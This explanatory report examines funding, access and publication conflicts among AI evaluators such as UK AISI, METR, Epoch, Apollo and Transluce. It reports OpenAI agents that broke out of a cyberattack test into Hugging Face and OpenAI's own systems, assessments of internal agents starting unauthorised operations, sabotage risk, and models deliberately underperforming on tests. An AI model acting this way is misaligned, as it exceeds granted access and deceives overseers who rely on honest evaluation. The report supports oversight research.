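Some of the companies that UK AISI tests do fund another of its activities, the Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers who study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The project began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Both companies also provided computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's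 contribution is about a fifth of the fund.

This money goes to researchers elsewhere, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applicants, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals before 60 won grants. If OpenAI had withdrawn its money, some economists and mathematicians might have gone without a grant, but UK AISI could still have paid its testers. Keeping the fund separate from the testing budget therefore removes the most direct threat, that a tester might soften a finding to protect her own job.

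The institute still has a wider interest in good relations with its sponsors. The government calls the Alignment Project the institute's "flagship", and UK AISI's alignment staff advise grant recipients. A public quarrel with OpenAI could make the next round harder to fund. The government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute has already awarded the first £27 million, so the companies can now withhold little except support for future work.

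The fund's advisers have interests too. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was on OpenAI's board when he became an adviser at the launch. Transformer mentioned this at the time, but the government's February 2026 announcement gave only his university post. The same announcement identified Sydney Levine as a Google DeepMind scientist. Advisers like these might influence which research questions get funded, but they have no obvious way to change the result of a test.

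Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, has a more direct interest in the grants because one of the 60 went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The government describes the advisory board as leading the project, but UK AISI does not mention the advisers in its account of the selection, so Bengio may have had no part in the decision.

### METR's donors

METR takes no money from developers, and *Why donate?* says it also cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its rule was looser at the time of the fundraising post, when METR was open to gifts from developers' staff as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR listed this as an example of its "conflicting incentives". Employees of a developer often own shares in it, so a large gift from one of them could have created much the same conflict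 as a gift from the company.

METR names many of its supporters, including the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Having many donors gives METR some protection, because each has less power over it than a single donor would. But the list does not give amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether METR could manage without the largest of them. The list may also be incomplete, since it ends with "many others" and METR's confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels from public to tightly restricted, covers funding (METR, 2026).

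Two public bodies pay METR as well. UK AISI is on the list of supporters, and the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, pays for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR calls the European contract "a small part" of its income and gives no figure for either.

UK AISI's support makes it harder to treat the two evaluators' findings as separate confirmation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared cause, both will miss it about 11 per cent of the time, so a second clean report still helps, but much less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

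METR and UK AISI could make the same mistake because a developer gave them the same weakened version of a model, or because they used similar tasks. These shared causes are probably more important than a grant from UK AISI to METR, which might make METR reluctant to disagree in public but gives UK AISI no similar reason to agree. METR also works with UK AISI as a partner and advises the European AI Office on methods, so three official-looking results might all rest on one approach to testing. Their findings still count as separate confirmation, but they deserve less weight, mainly when they report no problems. If METR shows step by step how a model broke out of a test environment, others can check the record, so METR's funding matters little.

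### Donors who own shares

Critics have also looked at where the donors' money comes from. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

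The best-documented shareholding belongs to the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to a Forbes report quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million that November, and later at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion at a company valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring "no personal benefit".

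Kevin Bass, a Substack author, claimed in September 2026 that this stake helps to pay for METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker whose founding partner is Good Ventures. Nothing in the list supports the claim, but the list does not rule it out, because donors can fund METR through pooled funds without being named.

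The connection is clearer at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says it did not receive the Anthropic shares. One couple's philanthropy has a stake in Anthropic and close ties to Epoch's largest listed donor, but this does not establish that money from the shares paid for Epoch's work.

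A foundation with Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises, so an evaluator it funds might conceivably go easy on Claude in the hope of a larger grant. That is a weak motive, since one report would rarely move the price much and the evaluator might not get any of the gain. Some donors may give evaluators the opposite incentive. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the risks of AI. Funders who give because they fear AI might be more disappointed by a reassuring report than by an alarming one.

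Bak-Coleman's better point is that nobody can apply METR's own conflict-of-interest test to a donor whose holdings are secret. He quotes the test from METR's policy, in which staff are asked whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent testing published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators.

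Evaluators can own shares in the AI industry or have developers as shareholders. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, and argues that gains on them would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. Its position is a little like that of Anna, the invented tester with shares, though Epoch discloses the practice and says its portfolio is diversified.

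In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors to work with its internal systems. If Anthropic still has the stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of a company that assesses OpenAI's safety. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid it, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

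### Free tokens

Developers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. METR uses the "significant free tokens" it receives for evaluations, research and engineering.

Free model access raises different problems depending on whether METR uses it for testing or for other work. A developer that wants its model tested has to supply the model, but free tokens for METR's other research and engineering are a benefit that the test does not require. In an earlier fundraising post, METR acknowledged that several developers gave it free access for research even when it was not testing anything for them, and it counted this among its conflicting incentives.

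It isn't clear whether the tokens count as payment. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), counts credits for model use as a form of compensation to assessors. By OpenAI's definition, METR does accept compensation, although it has never taken a fee. METR doesn't put a value on the tokens in its account of its funding, so outsiders can't compare them with the donations.

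METR could afford to buy some of its tokens, perhaps with a grant like the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch for a computing budget in July 2026. If METR paid the ordinary price for its everyday use of released models, a developer could no longer punish it by withdrawing free tokens, though the developer would still control access to unreleased models.

A developer can control an evaluator's results even when it pays no fee. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

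### Fees from the company under test

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, credits or both. It says that some decline and that compensation never depends on the result, but it does not say which assessors accept. OpenAI lists an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular, a firm that tests models' ability to attack computer systems, among those that outsiders published after OpenAI's review, but it does not say whether Irregular took a fee.

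Disclosure may not be entirely up to the assessor. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts that class the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor who signed such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much OpenAI had paid.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry like others. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It also takes no grants or investments, outside its contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The document does not give Apollo's prices or the share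 of its income that comes from each developer.

Apollo's rule about grants is stricter than the British government's practice. UK AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and also runs a fund to which both companies contribute. Apollo's rule would probably forbid this arrangement if Apollo ran the fund.

There is a reasonable case for charging developers fees. Testing is expensive, and a company that profits from a model should arguably pay to have it checked. An evaluator could also publish the amount of a fee, whereas a gift of tokens is hard to value. An evaluator that charges the full cost of its work can turn down favours and doesn't need to spend time courting donors who may lose interest in AI next year.

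Banning payment by result means that Apollo earns nothing extra for a clean report, but a developer can still give the next contract to someone else after a bad report. Auditors face this problem too, but a large accounting firm has many clients, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. An evaluator with five equal customers loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. The pressure to write favourable reports would be much weaker if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, even if the developer still paid.

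OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show how much can depend on one customer. OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess it from the inside. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will supply the tools and computing for the first stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish its findings, but that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. That sounds more like consultancy than inspection. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI and the assessors called the work "collaborations" and that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor.

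### The FrontierMath case

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created to measure how well models reason. Epoch did not disclose this when it presented the benchmark in November 2024, and most readers learned of OpenAI's role only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions.

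Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also planned to keep a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

The funding and the access raised different doubts. Because OpenAI was the customer, people could suspect Epoch of designing a test that suited OpenAI's models, although a company that wants to improve its models has good reason to pay for a hard test. The access weakened the score as evidence, because a model may still have solved the problems fairly, but the score could not prove it once OpenAI had seen them. Outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise that they had not known about when the benchmark came out. If Epoch had disclosed both facts at the start, outsiders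 could have discounted the score as soon as OpenAI announced it, or waited for a result on problems that OpenAI had not seen.

Epoch now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. It also wants full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Other donors have since funded parts of the FrontierMath work. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark, and that December, Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of a new set of unsolved problems.

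Epoch still works with OpenAI and lists two engagements with it in 2026, one to audit FrontierMath's data and one on software to check answers to the unsolved problems. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Epoch discloses the exact amount of most large donations it receives, but gives only the year and subject of its work with companies. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

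## Access to models and control over publication

METR doesn't take developers' money, but it needs access to their models to test them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, as saying of evaluators' privileged access that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". METR's reputation, and some of its appeal to donors and recruits, rests on access to models that others cannot see, so losing that access could hurt it more than losing a fee would. A developer that ends the relationship loses a reviewer and some credibility, but it can still release its model. It may be more reluctant to shut out a government evaluator.

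### What a developer controls

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and decide which ones to show outsiders. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. An early checkpoint may be weaker than the model customers get, but a final candidate arrives when there is little time left to change anything, and the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during that internal use and depend as much on the company's own controls as on the model.

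The developer also decides how long the testers have and which safeguards it removes for them. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models meant for the public, and it gives deeper access when it agrees that a test needs it. For GPT-5, the groups testing skills in biology and computer attacks tried the model with and without its safeguards. Removing safeguards matters because a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is declining to show it. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which may reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

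To check a company's claims, an evaluator needs internal documents, records and conversations with staff as well as the model. The developer may have some control over what the evaluator publishes, as well as over access. It can loosen one control and tighten the other, for instance by showing an evaluator a great deal but letting it publish very little. An evaluator that accepts only what it can freely publish may end up testing the same product as everyone else.

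### From secret pilots to reviewed reports

METR's terms have changed considerably since the GPT-4 and Claude pilots of 2023, when it had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. When it later explained the limits of the GPT-4 test, it quoted OpenAI's published account of them.

By August 2025, METR could publish a full report on GPT-5, but OpenAI reviewed it first. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what was removed: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist". He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a document not intended as formal oversight.

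The checklist is the most important item on Sato's list. METR uses such checklists to have a company confirm the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. It asked Anthropic to complete one in 2025, when it reviewed the company's pilot "sabotage risk report", an assessment of the danger that Claude might secretly work against the people using it. METR could not publish Anthropic's responses either, so in both cases the public got METR's conclusion without some of the assurances it relied on.

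Anthropic showed METR far more for that review than it had in 2023. It supplied an unredacted draft of an internal team's criticism of the report, sample data from its own tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR described the redactions in the public version. For a later review, METR read five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each place where non-public evidence affected a conclusion, so that readers know when they are relying on METR's word.

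OpenAI's contracts help explain why evaluators had so little control over publication. Under one excerpt that OpenAI published in November 2025, a tester may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, no confidential information is disclosed without permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester produced by using them, so the tester needs OpenAI's permission to disclose its own results.

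The clause treats a model as unreleased if it has not been released by the proposed date of publication. A tester who waits for the launch therefore has more freedom to publish than one who wants to warn people beforehand, but the launch might never happen. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, but not those covering trade secrets.

OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are sensible grounds, but the published clause requires OpenAI's approval without limiting its reasons for refusing, and OpenAI does not say whether it has ever refused. In October 2026 it told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The approach it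 described is much less restrictive than the terms in the 2025 excerpts, but those excerpts are only illustrative and may not match any particular evaluator's contract.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February.

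METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report, including its overall judgement of the industry. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR committed to mentioning a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls "a subjective judgment call". At the start of the report, METR states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But it also says that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note, so readers have to trust METR's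 judgment of what is important as well as its honesty.

One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies supplied. A week is enough time to correct a mistake, prepare a press statement or complain.

The last term, silent exit, let a company leave the pilot for any reason, without the public being told, at any point before it approved non-public information for the report.

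METR says with unusual frankness that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says it nevertheless stands by its claims and conclusions.

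Both statements can be true, because METR is admitting to omissions, not false claims. A weak and irrelevant criticism probably should have been left out anyway. Omitting it would skew the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, and readers who have only the finished text cannot check whether it did. The public lost more from the decision about comparisons. A customer choosing between Claude and Gemini would like to know which company has the worse controls. Public comparisons would give a company that might come last a reason to improve its controls, but also a reason not to take part.

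METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the depth of access with letting METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. An outsider with access only to the public models could hardly have ruled out such a durable operation with any confidence.

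### What silent exit could do to the record

If companies can quietly leave an assessment before publication, the industry can look safer than it is even when every published word is true. Suppose that 1,000 companies (far more than exist) are assessed and 30 per cent get a bad result. Half of those leave before publication, as do 5 per cent of the other companies, perhaps because they are short of staff.

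| | Assessed | Leave | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Other result | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 815 |

Bad results make up 150 of the 815 published, or about 18 per cent. More generally, if *p* is the share of bad results, *a* the share of companies with bad results that leave and *b* the share of the others that leave, the published share is *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]. However many companies leave, the published share differs from *p* only if *a* and *b* differ.

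These figures are purely illustrative. No exit from METR's pilot is documented, and the right to leave is not evidence that anyone used it.

The same example shows why a company would want to leave without the public knowing. Of the 185 companies that leave, 150 have bad results, so a company known to have left would have about an 81 per cent chance of having a bad result. Publishing the names would be useful to the public but very unfair to the other 35. One compromise is to publish only the number of exits. A reader who knew that 185 of the 1,000 companies had left could work out that the true share of bad results was between 15 and 33.5 per cent. With only four or five companies, though, almost anyone could guess which had left.

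METR's confidentiality policy properly protects other people's secrets, but it would probably also keep an exit secret. Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has given METR an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information, and the policy warns them that confirming a lack of access can also reveal something.

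Ending silent exit might not remove the distortion. A company that feared a bad result could refuse to join, so readers would see much the same selection of results and METR would learn nothing. A company that can leave quietly may be willing to start, and METR may then have time to tell the company's managers what is wrong. That helps the company's safety but does not make the public record more complete.

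### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. The terms of their investigation matter because investigating an accident can embarrass a company much more than a routine test.

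OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated, and its planned remedies. METR and Redwood could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it or had responded well. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published.

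The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. After the first visit they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. After the second they pointed out that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI's cooperation is evidence of good faith, and METR says that it greatly improved the report. But the investigators depended on OpenAI to invite them back, and a report written after the first visit would have rested on much less data.

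METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

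METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. But METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. For its GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reports, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not affect the tone. How much the tone changed this time is unknown. Tone matters a lot in a report on an accident, because most people will remember whether it sounded alarming.

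METR admits that it was worried not only about its own access but also about giving developers a reason to keep outside researchers away from the next serious incident, and that this affected its decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It again stands by its substantive claims.

The arrangement fell short of what METR had asked for a month earlier. According to The Decoder, METR wanted researchers conducting a thorough investigation to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had also suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI is a fair example of one.

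### Evaluators inside the companies

The attack renewed interest in an old idea, that evaluators should work inside a company as bank examiners do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host "embedded evaluators" who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise, including "employee-like access" to internal systems, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or any influence on decisions.

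The companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators said an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's own published criteria include financial and operational independence. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in keeping Anthropic as a partner.

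As late as 5 October, despite the promises about publication, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods and conclusions. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports.

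Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR would have employee-level access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Anthropic decides who moves up, and the prospect of promotion could make a new evaluator cautious about its first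 report.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken rules on handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Embedded evaluators need employees who are willing to speak up, and Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to do so.

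OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Two of them, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce, have published their terms in some detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. Neither has the freedom that METR has at Anthropic.

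| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Talking to employees | They may share information as they would with a colleague | Only those OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names | Not mentioned in the published terms |
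| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

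Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only on released models. Embedding was supposed to let outsiders examine models before release, but the public will hear nothing from Transluce about that stage. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to the committee. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

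Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo is still free to reach its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo shows for them.

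METR's terms at OpenAI are less settled. OpenAI has said that METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of a particular kind and will set its own priorities within that run, but the two still have to agree on METR's access and resources.

Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a concern about her manager is unlikely to agree to talk.

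OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, seems right that people should be glad OpenAI did this voluntarily with credible partners, and should also say clearly that it fell short of what Altman had pledged.

Few results are available so far. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's latest risk report, but Anthropic had written that report in August, before METR's team arrived. Transluce is due to begin in early December, and Apollo has not announced a starting date. The right to publish findings that OpenAI dislikes will remain untested until one of them does so.

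### The case for cooperation

Defenders of these arrangements argue that evaluators would get no access without trust. Where no law gives an evaluator a right of access, the developer can refuse, and an evaluator that insisted on perfect terms in 2023 would have spent the following years testing public models. METR began with pilots under secrecy, then moved to reports that companies could review, then to an industry report that no company could veto, and finally to desks at Anthropic. Each step gave the companies some evidence that outsiders could see sensitive material without leaking or sensationalizing it.

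Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution. Details of a model's architecture are very valuable to competitors, and thieves target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR's concern about the next accident is also serious. If OpenAI opens its records after an attack and gets worse press coverage than a competitor that kept quiet, other companies will notice. A slightly gentler report now may be necessary to get any report after the next accident.

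The weakness in this argument is that an evaluator can always use it to justify being gentle, because there will always be another model and another accident. METR has responded by making concessions on emphasis, comparisons and minor details, but not on its conclusions, and by telling readers that it has done so. The disclosure helps readers, but they still can't tell how much METR conceded.

The terms also did not improve steadily as trust grew. In June 2026, a month after publishing a report that no company could veto, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions. The largest improvement, METR's terms at Anthropic, came after the Hugging Face attack, a public promise by Amodei and an open letter from the evaluators. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic was still asking evaluators for strict editorial control ten days before it announced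 those terms. METR's patience probably made it the obvious choice for the job, but public pressure may have influenced the terms more than patience did.

The developer's goodwill would still matter even if evaluators had a legal right of access. A court could order OpenAI to hand over a thousand transcripts, but the investigators at OpenAI also needed engineers willing to explain how the company had put the dataset together and what was missing from it.

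## Governments as testers, customers and promoters of AI

UK AISI and CAISI do not depend on developers' money for their testing, but each is a small office in a government that wants other things from the same developers. In a single year, that government may ask a company to build a data centre, buy the company's models for civil servants, use them in national defence and test them for dangerous abilities.

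Suppose a government tester finds a serious fault in a model a week before another official is due to sign a contract to use it in job centres. The tester has no money at stake, but her minister may have to explain why the government is buying something its own scientists have criticised, and may ask whether the report could be delayed. Accountants would call this an advocacy threat, and also an intimidation threat if the tester fears for her job.

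A government also suffers when a model fails, since attackers could use the model to break into the computer systems of the hospitals and tax offices the government runs. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the UK Parliament in February 2025 that AI could not bring the prosperity he hoped for unless the country dealt with its risks. The aims of promoting AI and managing its risks conflict more over when to publish faults than over whether to look for them.

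### Britain's agreements with the companies

The major developers give UK AISI their models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express. In May 2026, Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI to test its frontier models, alongside its agreement with CAISI. UK AISI has also recently expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Other parts of the government have made different agreements with the same companies. In February 2025 the technology department signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using Claude to improve public services, and announced it in the same press release as the institute's new name. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job-seekers on GOV.UK, its main website.

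The memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, was broader. OpenAI would explore investing in British data centres and expanding its London office, and the government would explore using OpenAI's models in justice, defence, security and education. They also promised to share more technical information through UK AISI, so the same document covered investment, possible sales to the government and testing. That October, the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 of its staff to use ChatGPT.

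Google has the widest set of ties to the British government. In July 2025 its cloud business agreed to help departments replace old computer systems and to train up to 100,000 civil servants. In September Google promised to invest £5 billion in Britain over two years, and the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract. A December agreement with Google DeepMind covers an automated materials-science laboratory and work on AI for schools.

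The memorandums are not legally binding, and none ties an investment or a purchase to the result of a safety test. They show that ministers have a stake in these companies' success. That is enough to create a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has pressured a tester.

The government has also begun to rely on frontier models for its own security. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October 2026 that such models had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This gives ministers a reason to want the most capable models quickly, including those whose ability to find vulnerabilities most worries the testers.

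### A new home in the Cabinet Office

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the public sector's adoption of AI moved with it. (The institute's website still called it a directorate of the old department in October.)

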